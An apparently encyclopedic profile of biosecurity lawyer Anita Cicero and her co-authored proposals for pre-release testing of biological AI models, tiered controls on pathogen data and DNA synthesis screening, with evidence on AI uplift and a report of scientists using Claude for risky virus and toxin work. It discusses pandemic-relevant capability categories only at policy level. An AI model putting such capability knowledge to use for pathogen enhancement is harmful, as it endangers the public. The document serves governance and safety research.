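# Anita Cicero on governing AI-enabled biological risks

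## Anita Cicero's career and the risk she wants governed

Anita Cicero is a lawyer who works on biosecurity policy, which aims to prevent epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and to prepare for those that happen anyway. She has spent her policy career at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), a research group that advises governments on epidemics and biological weapons. Since 2024 she has argued, almost always with co-authors, that governments should test a small class of AI models for pandemic-level dangers before developers release them, control a small part of the biological data that such models learn from, and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Some of the views below are her own, from interviews. Others come from work she signed with colleagues or from Center publications that don't carry her name.

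### From environmental law to biosecurity

Cicero studied at Oberlin College and Yale Law School and began as a trial attorney at the US Justice Department, where she represented the Environmental Protection Agency in civil suits over air, water and hazardous waste. In private practice she became managing partner of the Washington office of Drinker Biddle & Reath, responsible for more than 300 lawyers and staff. Much of her work there was building and running consortia, groups of drug companies that pool their efforts on a shared scientific or regulatory problem. Her staff profile at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Anita Cicero, JD*, lists the International Pharmaceutical Aerosols Consortium and the Alliance for Biosecurity among the groups she served as counsel. One consortium she managed worked on how to show, without data from human subjects, that a drug against a biological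 attack is effective. AI testing has a similar difficulty, since evaluators cannot run the dangerous experiment itself.

She joined the Center in early 2010 as deputy director and chief operating officer, according to its *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011). It was then called the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC and belonged to UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh. Her early projects included governance advice for CORDS, an organization that links regional disease surveillance networks. She later started exchanges on health security with India, Singapore, Indonesia, China and other countries. She also chairs two World Health Organization (WHO) working groups, one on dual-use research of concern and one on a governance framework for advanced life science research.

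Cicero was still deputy director in August 2024, when reporters quoted her on AI. By July 2026, the Center's site listed her as Senior Strategic Advisor. Her profile there does not date the change, and WHO's biography page, *Anita Cicero*, still gives the old title.

### The 2022 argument about risky pathogen research

Her position on AI grew out of an older argument about laboratories. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. In 2022, the US government was reviewing its two main policies on such research. Cicero co-wrote a *Science* article, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), that called for a thorough rewrite of both.

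One policy, from 2012, covered research on 15 listed agents and left the first assessment to the institution doing the work. The other, from 2017, covered experiments that enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", which it defined as both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It assigned the review to federal departments, only one of which had put such a policy in place. Neither policy covered research done without federal money.

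The six authors thought that COVID-19 had discredited the virulence requirement, because the virus overwhelmed health systems around the world while killing fewer than 1% of the people it infected. The last four influenza pandemics had reproduction numbers below 2, meaning that each case infected fewer than two others on average. Scientists also cannot predict well how far a given experiment will raise transmissibility. So the authors wanted review to depend on what an experiment could reasonably produce, instead of on whether the agent was on a short list. They also wanted the dual-use policy to cover all human, animal and plant pathogens.

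They also wanted independent experts from outside government to take part in reviews under their own names, and the government to publish its reasoning, including any dissents. A scientist who justified a dangerous experiment as a step toward a vaccine would have to supply evidence for that claim. Privately funded projects would no longer be exempt, and researchers who changed their plans after winning a grant would need a new review. Pannu and colleagues stressed that widening the scope of review need not stop the work, only require an independent assessment first. They conceded that this would take more staff and money, and that the government had not published what the existing system cost, which makes the cost of their plan hard to judge.

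The moral case was that other countries would bear a risk they had no say in. A pandemic that began in one country's laboratory would reach all of them, including those least able to respond. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, supported all six authors.

The article mentions AI only briefly, listing "computational methods" for designing enhanced pathogens among the kinds of information that reviewers should weigh. But the later AI proposals take much the same approach. They define a narrow category by its worst plausible outcome, require review beforehand, and apply regardless of who paid for the work. The analogy is imperfect because an experiment happens in one building, under an institution that can halt it, while a released model can be on thousands of computers within a day.

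### Two kinds of model, two kinds of harm

That difference depends on model weights, the numbers that define how a trained model operates. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, and a developer can't withdraw them once they are published, which is why there is an emphasis on testing before release. Training compute, another term that recurs in these debates, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10<sup>24</sup> is ten times 10<sup>23</sup>). It is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before any testing.

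The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page, which describes the Center's work on AI and biotechnology but doesn't name Cicero, singles out two classes of model. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are general-purpose systems that work mainly in text. Biological AI models learn from large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and can predict or design biological molecules. The worry about language models has mostly been that they could give people knowledge and guidance they lack, while the worry about biological models is that they could produce designs that no expert has. Both are dual-use because a model must learn something about what is harmful to design a safe vaccine.

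The Center wants governance to address at least two harms. The first is AI making it much easier or faster to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The second is AI substantially helping someone create new variants of pathogens or entirely new biological constructs. Both are limited to cases where the result could start a pandemic, or its equivalent among animals or plants. The Center acknowledges that some lesser biological harms also need governing.

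Cicero explained her view to TIME in August 2024, when *Science* published a proposal on AI models that she had written with colleagues. "We need to plan now," she said, adding that "some structured government oversight and requirements will be necessary" for especially powerful future tools. She expected better models to reduce the skill that a malicious person would need to cause harm. She also raised the possibility that a well-meaning researcher could create a pathogen that then escapes. Without proper oversight, she thought, AI-related biological risks could appear "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less", though she gave no probability. She was also wary of excessive regulation, and said that the last thing she and her co-authors wanted was to "cut the industry off at the knees".

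At a think-tank event in Washington that month, she gave a reason for acting before the evidence is in. "I think we need to listen to the AI developers," she said, about what the next generation of models may be able to do. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reports that she also pointed to automated laboratories and laboratories that customers operate remotely, either of which could reduce the expertise an experiment requires. Developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also have commercial reasons to talk up what is coming. Their forecasts therefore need checking, and government testing would be one way to do that.

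### The skeptics' case in 2024

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, spoke at the same event and disagreed. She said that producing biological weapons is "very complex, very complicated", and that people had the mistaken impression that AI's information makes it easy. She wanted researchers to understand the capabilities of biological AI models better before anyone regulated them.

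Four months later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) defended that view in detail in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They described the steps that lead to harm: someone has to form an intention, turn it into an idea and then into biological data, make a live agent from the data, grow and test it, and spread it. A chatbot helps mostly with the early steps. The later ones require materials, equipment and practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study linking better information to success in those later steps.

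They then went through the four studies of language models available at the time. In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, a policy research institute, randomly assigned 45 people to work with the internet alone or with a language model as well, and the second group's plans did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, without full details of its methods. On biological models, Peppin and colleagues argued that even AlphaFold, the well-known predictor of protein structures, had limits that made it difficult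 to move from computer to laboratory work.

The null results came from samples so small that a trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Peppin and colleagues noted the small samples and claimed only that the evidence did not show a present danger. They left open what later models might do.

The two camps are closer than they look. Cicero and her co-authors had conceded in *Science* that existing models probably did not "substantially contribute" to biological risk, and they wanted regulators to start with much the same models that Peppin and colleagues recommended watching, which are those built for biology rather than general-purpose ones. They disagree mainly about the order of steps. Cicero wants testing requirements in place by the time a dangerous capability arrives, while her critics want a sound account of the danger first, because badly designed mandatory tests will produce results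 that mean little. This objection seems to be the most durable one the skeptics have, since it does not depend on how good the models are.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

The models have become far better since. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop such weapons. In the company's trial, participants with the model did 2.53 times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This supports Cicero's position, but less than it first appears to, because Anthropic called the decision precautionary and had not established that the model would provide such help.

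Tests on computers point strongly in the same direction. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models three practical tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. They also paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience to attempt the tasks without AI, with up to five hours per task, and collected 175 hours of their work. Every model beat the median expert on every task. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and their average scores ranged from just 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, perhaps partly because the tasks required programming. Still, the result undercuts the claim that these systems merely repeat what a search engine would find. Liu and colleagues also tried one routine task on real laboratory equipment, with a human assistant, and it worked in all three attempts.

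Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices without them, and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The advantage mostly disappears in the laboratory. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 novices attempted tasks modeled on virology laboratory work. Those with language models did an estimated 1.42 times as well, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit. This trial is the best recent evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position, but it tested mid-2025 models and people who had little idea what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer.

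Trained people may be the more important group. In 2026 Anthropic asked 33 PhD-level biologists to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available score, against 37% for those with only the internet. This supports Cicero's view that AI is increasing the risk, but the reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable, which supports the skeptics' view that the increase was still limited.

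There is less evidence about biological AI models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that a Stanford team had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. This weakens the argument that designs from such models remain purely digital, but specialists did the work, so it is little evidence of what anyone else could do. They also cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two or three years, though the survey is better evidence of concern in Washington than of the risk itself.

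In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Two involved plans to alter viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, one involved a grant application on poxviruses, and two involved the computational study or redesign of venoms and toxins. Anthropic did not allege that any of these people intended harm. The amount of help varied widely. In one of the virus cases, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with some of Anthropic's weakest models, but Anthropic judged their help with analysis and study design to be mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, a much stronger model drafted the entire application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

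These were trained scientists, some with institutions and laboratories behind them, and Anthropic itself declined to read the cases as a sign of imminent AI-assisted threats. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the cases fit one of Cicero's concerns rather well, that a legitimate researcher's project could go badly wrong. They also show that testing the model alone can settle little, because the same request may come from a vaccine developer or a weapons program. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably tell the two apart. It now thinks that the strongest biological capabilities should go only to users with a verified identity and institution.

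In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the physician Céline Gounder drew a more political lesson, writing that the company had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails behind it. She credited Anthropic with blocking all five projects, which slightly overstates what it did. By the company's own account, its automated filter let the two toxin projects proceed largely unimpeded. The filter was designed to work this way because it mainly guards against novices making known weapons.

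## Choosing which AI models to review and testing them before release

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), a proposal Cicero co-signed in *Science* that August, calls on national governments to pass laws on advanced biological AI models. These laws would supply the legal backing that Anthropic's safeguards lack. In the United States, one federal agency could have the authority to examine a narrow class of models before release. Independent evaluators would try to bring out any ability to contribute substantially to a large-scale danger, such as a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Officials would then decide, "with a presumption toward openness", whether to restrict the model. They might limit who can use it, or require the developer to keep the model on its own computers and let others query it from outside.

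Models outside the narrow class would face no review. The ten authors did not specify which agency would review the others, but they wanted it to design its tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched to evaluate advanced models. They also wanted the agency to have enough money to work quickly, though they set no deadline for its decisions.

### Why voluntary commitments are not enough

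Developers of biological models had already made commitments in the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement, published earlier in 2024. They promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, run them before release, and buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Cicero signed as a supporter, and TIME reported 175 signers that August.

Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promises but thought they were not enough on their own. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there was no agreed standard for assessing the risk. Society does not rely on scientists' ethics alone when they experiment on people or handle live Ebola virus, and the authors saw no reason to treat the riskiest models differently.

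Later figures mostly support them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented risk assessments for only 2.5%. Frontier language models made up 60% of the models with assessments. Among models other than frontier language models, 1.4% had any documented safeguard. These low figures are partly to be expected, because most biological models pose no serious danger and need no assessment. The survey doesn't report how many of the risky models went unassessed, which would be a more useful number.

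Voluntary commitments can work when a developer has the right help. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, cited the Biodesign statement as their reason for assessing it before release. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported that they had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. They also confirmed that the model's predictions about human viral proteins bore no relation to laboratory measurements. But three of the *Science* proposal's authors were on the Evo 2 team, and few academic groups have such expertise. The team also published the model's weights, and further training by others can undo a developer's precautions.

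Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the law to cover private companies as well as researchers with federal grants. Companies had built some of the leading models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and the rising cost of computing was likely to move more of the work into industry. Drug regulation provides a precedent, since the Food and Drug Administration requires companies to meet ethical standards in the human trials that support an approval, whoever pays for them. Epoch AI's survey strengthens the case for covering companies. It found that universities still produce the vast majority of published biological models, but companies are far more prominent among the most notable ones.

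### Which models would count

A model would need review if it met either a compute test or a data test. The compute test applies to models trained with very large computational resources on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. Bloomfield and colleagues gave more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example of very large computational resources. The data test applies to models trained with less computing but on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking viruses' genetics to their capacity for pandemic spread.

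Evo 2 and ESM3, a model that designs proteins, are two of the largest biological models. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training their largest versions took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, respectively. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement of that model, also gives a figure of just over 10<sup>24</sup>. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences once they passed 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Evo 2 used about 23 times that many and ESM3 about 11 times. To meet the compute test in the *Science* proposal, however, Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times the computing it used, and ESM3 about 93 times.

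The remaining test, which concerns training data, probably wouldn't apply to either model. Evo 2's developers trained it on curated genomes that excluded the viruses of most concern and then published the whole dataset, so the data were neither especially sensitive nor hard to get. ESM3 was trained on billions of natural proteins. Read literally, the rule would have allowed both models to be released without review. That may be acceptable for Evo 2, which did poorly on human viruses, but officials know how it performed only because the developers chose to test it.

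The compute test therefore does not currently cover any model built purely for biology. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the largest training runs for such models still used around 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A frontier language model might use enough computing to meet the test, but it would also have to be trained on very large quantities of biological data.

Lowering the computing threshold would have limited benefit, because computing power is a poor guide to biological danger. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* made this objection to rules designed for chatbots, which may do little about specialized biological tools. Epoch AI concluded that the quality and availability of data limit biological models more than computing does, and that computing may matter even less for misuse. About one in five models in its survey was adapted from an existing one, which usually takes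 far less computing than training a new model. A compute test does have an advantage, because officials can apply it without making a judgment about biology.

Cicero's colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI*, which does not name her, used a computing-power threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> instead of 10<sup>26</sup>. It also added a third route to review, for models whose developers claim a dangerous capability. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), which Cicero co-wrote, drops the computing-power threshold. It proposes reviewing a model if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. This rule is better than the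 original because it would cover a small model built for a risky purpose, but it depends much more on developers' honesty and on somebody classifying the data.

Bloomfield and colleagues had wanted regulators to have some freedom to make such changes to the definition as the technology changed. They expected that models able to run laboratory experiments on their own might need review even if they had not been trained on biological data. Cicero made the same point to TIME, asking readers to imagine "100 million Chief Science Officers of Pfizer" working around the clock at 100 times normal speed.

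### What evaluators should look for

A law that requires tests can be only as effective as those tests, and few existed in 2024. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* comment that Cicero co-wrote, described one. Since July of that year, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been working with OpenAI to assess how well GPT-4o, a language model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and separating materials in a centrifuge. Cicero and her four co-authors thought much more was necessary, and they urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve the most attention and what testing and safeguards would be adequate.

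In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and six colleagues, including Cicero, recommended that evaluators test for "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that would help create or enhance a pandemic-capable pathogen. They rejected lists of pathogens for this purpose, as Cicero and others had for laboratory research in 2022. A list makes a rule easy to follow, but biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and the result may not match anything on the list. People who trust a list may also stop watching for new dangers. They would still use lists to control access to the organisms themselves.

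They gave examples of emerging AI capabilities in each category that US policy already used for dual-use experiments. The categories include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects, and overcoming immunity or treatment. They judged that AI had fully achieved only one of the listed capabilities, which concerned immunity, so most of the capabilities they wanted evaluators to test for were still forecasts. A year later, however, Hanke and colleagues reported that models could increasingly predict viral properties that once took animal experiments to establish.

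Pannu and colleagues would test first for pandemic-level dangers. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people can do great harm, but that harm is self-limiting, while a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading. They recognized that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on smaller, more likely accidents. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues called testing for every possible accident or misdeed "an infeasibly large challenge" and thought that trying would sacrifice too much knowledge. The published version says only that it would be "a significant challenge".

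Tests limited to pandemic risks would not have covered the two toxin projects that Anthropic reported in 2026. Cicero presented pandemic testing as a minimum, telling TIME that there needed to be "some kind of floor", with pandemic-level risks included "in addition to other things". She also wanted the reviews to include highly capable language models, which the *Science* proposal would cover only if they met one of its two criteria. Starting with pandemics makes sense for a new agency with a small staff, but it would be harder to defend if the agency never went on to test for other risks.

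### How the tests would work

Evaluators can test a language model with a set of questions, but many biological models don't produce text, so they need computational tasks instead. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's response to the AI Safety Institute gives the example of ESM3, whose developers compared a version trained without potentially concerning viral proteins with one trained on the fuller data. They used both versions to predict how mutations affect proteins, and could score the predictions against published laboratory results. Leaving out the data made the model worse on viral proteins without unduly harming its performance on others. The Center recommended building a standard set of such tests from benchmarks that developers already use to measure performance, which would be cheap and familiar.

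Because the models are dual-use, a benchmark score that shows how well a model predicts which viral variants will escape a vaccine also shows how useful the model would be to an attacker. So officials would still have to decide who should have the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed harmless proxies for tests that would be dangerous to run directly. To find out whether an AI-controlled laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen without human help, evaluators might check whether it could make a benign one and measure the percentage of steps it automated.

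Evidence from language models shows how proxies can mislead. The developers of the Virology Capabilities Test worked with 57 expert virologists to write 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, many of them deliberately hard to look up. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they describe the test as a reasonable proxy for useful ability. But answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, as the uncertain results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggest. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that existing tests provide no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little. It still argues that the risk is plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards.

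Testing models one at a time may also miss dangers that come from combining them. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) argues that the risk arises from the connections among models, databases and laboratories, not from any one of them. Pannu and colleagues had already noted that none of the small studies they knew of had assessed language models, biological models and robots working together. Their preprint recommends judging each capability by what it could lead to in combination with others. That is the right approach, but it is much harder to turn into a standard test than assessing each model separately.

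Finally, Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluators to decide in advance what the thresholds are and what happens when a model crosses one. Otherwise, a developer will be arguing about the standard after it has paid for the model and seen the result. They discussed early thresholds from two companies. OpenAI had defined four levels of risk, based partly on what a model would enable an expert or a novice to do. Anthropic had used a 25% gain in accuracy on weapons-related questions over people using Google alone, but had not published the questions. The possible responses to a model crossing a threshold ranged from removing dangerous knowledge from it to restricting its users. Pannu and colleagues did not propose a number of their own in either the preprint or the published paper, and they acknowledged in the preprint that it is difficult to define how much help is too much.

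### Reviewing a model before anyone builds it

By the time evaluators test a finished model, its developer has spent the money and wants to publish. Safeguards also cost more to add at that stage. Hanke and colleagues therefore want a review before training begins, in addition to the later tests. They think early review suits biological models because developers build many of them for a stated purpose. A team that sets out to predict how viruses evade immunity presumably expects to succeed, whereas general-purpose models often acquire abilities that nobody planned.

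Their process has five steps:

1. The developers check whether the planned model meets either trigger, an expected capability of concern or sensitive training data.
2. If it does, reviewers assess the risk. They consider how severe the capabilities are, how many pathogens they apply to, whether the model would outdo those already available, and how openly the team means to share it.
3. Reviewers assess the benefits, looking for a clear near-term use in public health and asking whether a less risky approach would achieve the same thing.
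4. They combine the two assessments into an overall judgment.
5. They recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as leaving out some data or committing in advance to restrict access if a later test goes badly. As a last resort, they can advise against building the model.

At a university, the lead researcher would flag the project and an institutional board would help with the review. Funders would check grant applications, and companies would use ethics boards. Hanke and colleagues would make the process voluntary at first and, once it proved workable, mandatory for models that could pose pandemic-level harms.

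This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 proposal, which rejected reliance on voluntary assessment partly because academics are in a hurry to publish. Hanke and colleagues admit that a lead researcher might not flag a project if doing so could cost money or future funding, and that a company might put its commercial interests first. They also admit that experts may disagree about what a team can "reasonably" anticipate, and suggest at least two independent reviewers and an anonymized registry of past decisions. They found no binding requirements anywhere for reducing the misuse risks of biological models, so a voluntary start may be the only realistic one, though it would be least effective with the developers who most need reviewing.

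### The cost to science

How far review would slow research depends on how many models it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote of a "narrow set" and Hanke and colleagues of a "small fraction", but neither group gave a figure. In Epoch AI's survey, researchers could identify the training data of 1,009 models, and 38 of those used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that mainly serves pathogen research. Many of the 38 would be harmless, and some risky models would use other data, but a rough guess from this count is dozens of reviews over a year or two rather than thousands. That seems manageable if each review is quick. Hanke and colleagues worry that slow or inconsistent mandatory reviews could drive developers to countries with weaker oversight, which might increase the overall risk.

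It therefore matters where developers are based. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States, while 83% had at least one in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. Of the 20 models that used the most computing, 18 involved an American author. They concluded that the United States was a promising place to begin, but that other governments should adopt similar rules so that developers could not choose the country with the laxest ones. They wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to put effective testing ahead of international uniformity if the two conflicted.

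The case for starting in the United States still holds, but it is weaker than in 2024. In Epoch AI's newer survey, the United States and China together account for a majority of models, but the United States alone does not. About 29% of the models with known developers came from organizations in more than one country, so an American rule would need to specify which of those joint projects it covers.

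## Controls on biological data and gene synthesis, and advice to the US government

Two of the proposed rules for choosing AI models depend on whether developers use sensitive data, so somebody has to decide which data are sensitive. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Cicero and her co-authors proposed sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels used to set how laboratories contain dangerous organisms. Most data would stay at the lowest level, where anyone could use them.

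The proposed controls focus on new virology data, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia academic. The main concern is functional data, which link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Biologists find it hard to predict these traits from a genome sequence alone, and a model that learned the connection could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Functional data are also scarce, which Pannu and colleagues described in 2025 as a barrier to better biological models.

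In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the *Science* article's senior author, Jaspreet Pannu, gave a practical reason for controlling data. Academic biologists constantly build on each other's openly shared models, so she thought restricting the models would probably be intractable. Functional data are expensive to produce and require a laboratory and expertise, so controlling them would require fewer people to change what they do. The focus on data is a shift in emphasis from the 2024 proposal, which relied mainly on reviewing models.

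### The five levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels in more detail. Cicero is not one of its authors, but they thank her for comments and mention continuing work with her on the subject.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Data that could teach a model the general makeup of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use |
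| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

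At Levels 3 and 4, the data would sit in trusted research environments. Researchers would send their code there and take away only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers this kind of access to health records in England, but AI training would need much more computing power. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the environment, since releasing it could spread the capabilities it learned from that data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

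Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would remain at Level 0 and that the top levels would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer, though she acknowledged that nobody has counted. The lower levels seem broader, because Level 1 covers ordinary genetic sequences from any virus that infects an animal or plant. Its controls are mild, but they would affect many more scientists than the top levels.

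Before collecting data, the lead researcher would decide which level applied. An institutional or regional committee would check that decision by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most concerning experiments, and researchers could appeal decisions against them to a separate, neutral body. The proposal draws on the experience of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, whose committees control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and scientists have found their decisions difficult or impossible to appeal.

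The paper criticizes older research policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet it defines Levels 1 to 4 by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. It leaves the Board to turn these definitions into objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities. Such rules would be easier to follow, but they would bring back something like the pathogen lists that Cicero and others rejected as a basis for testing models.

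### Objections to data controls

The rules would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that trying to withdraw data already online would probably fail and could harm research and public health. She thinks controls can still work because most of the data needed for future models do not exist yet. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports part of this argument, concluding that biological AI will probably keep depending on large datasets.

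The evidence that withholding data works supports the proposal less than it seems to, because it comes mainly from Evo 2 and ESM3, whose developers left existing viral sequences out of the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* shares some authors with a study that trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, which improved its predictions about such viruses. The proposed rules would control only new data, so they could not prevent this kind of training on existing sequences.

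Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues assume that functional data add a more dangerous kind of capability, but they acknowledge that this has barely been tested. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and the levels will need revision if sequences turn out to be enough to produce the dangerous capabilities. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also reports that some experts doubt excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data. Experiments that add and remove particular kinds of data could answer this objection, and it would be sensible to run more of them before Congress fixes the levels in law.

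Critics also worry that controls would reduce openness. WHO considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Virologist Opinions* warns that badly designed rules could stifle the benefits of AI without reducing biological risk much, and that judging the danger by a purely theoretical potential for misuse may overstate it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* points out that promotion committees reward scientists for publishing code and models openly, and seldom for releasing them under controls. That paper discusses access to models, but scientists who share data face much the same incentive.

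The conflict would be worst at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same academic, suggests that much early research on the virus would have fallen into Level 3 or 4. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before anyone had declared a pandemic. Under the *Science* article's proposal, an expert panel could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but with COVID-19 it would have had to act before knowing how serious the outbreak was.

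An automatic exemption for newly discovered human pathogens would deal with much of this. It would not help with older data, though. Pannu recalled that vaccine designers knew which protein to target in 2020 because of years of research on the first SARS virus. Under the proposal, approved researchers could still use comparable data, but they would need approval quickly, ideally before an outbreak.

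Enforcement is difficult because one copy of the data on an open website can undo the controls everywhere. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want a law that covers every scientist, whoever pays for the work, and similar rules in other countries with major biological laboratories. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (2026), a podcast discussion with Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, also considers imposing the controls through NIH grant conditions. That would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but it would miss privately funded research, which the government knows least about. Pannu thinks even small barriers would help, since she worries more about lone actors and small groups than about states.

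A group of more than 100 researchers, formed around the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, endorsed data controls in general. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstated their agreement by reporting that they had endorsed the framework. Yassif signed the group's statement and still considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be.

### Screening orders for DNA

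A digital design cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical genetic material. Many researchers order synthetic DNA and RNA from specialist companies, which screen orders before shipping them. In this process, called gene synthesis screening, software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens, and a human expert examines anything suspicious. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order.

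Companies developed these checks voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. Pannu said that 80% of companies now screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian, 2026) gives the nonprofit Sentinel Bio's target for 2030 as more than 80%, which suggests that the two figures measure different things. The target requires checks on both orders and customers, and it covers companies that sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

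Cicero's position on screening is known from joint papers, mainly the 2024 *Science* proposal. In it, Bloomfield and colleagues "strongly support" a legal requirement to screen, which no country had at the time. They also say screening cannot replace the review of AI models.

They contrast this with the view that controlling the step from digital design to physical DNA would be enough, because a biological model's output is harmless by itself. They attribute this argument to the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church. Screening at that step applies when someone tries to obtain a possibly dangerous physical object, leaves scientists free to build and share whatever models they like, and works the same way whether a design came from an AI model or a textbook. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite Baker and Church's warning that people could misuse protein design.

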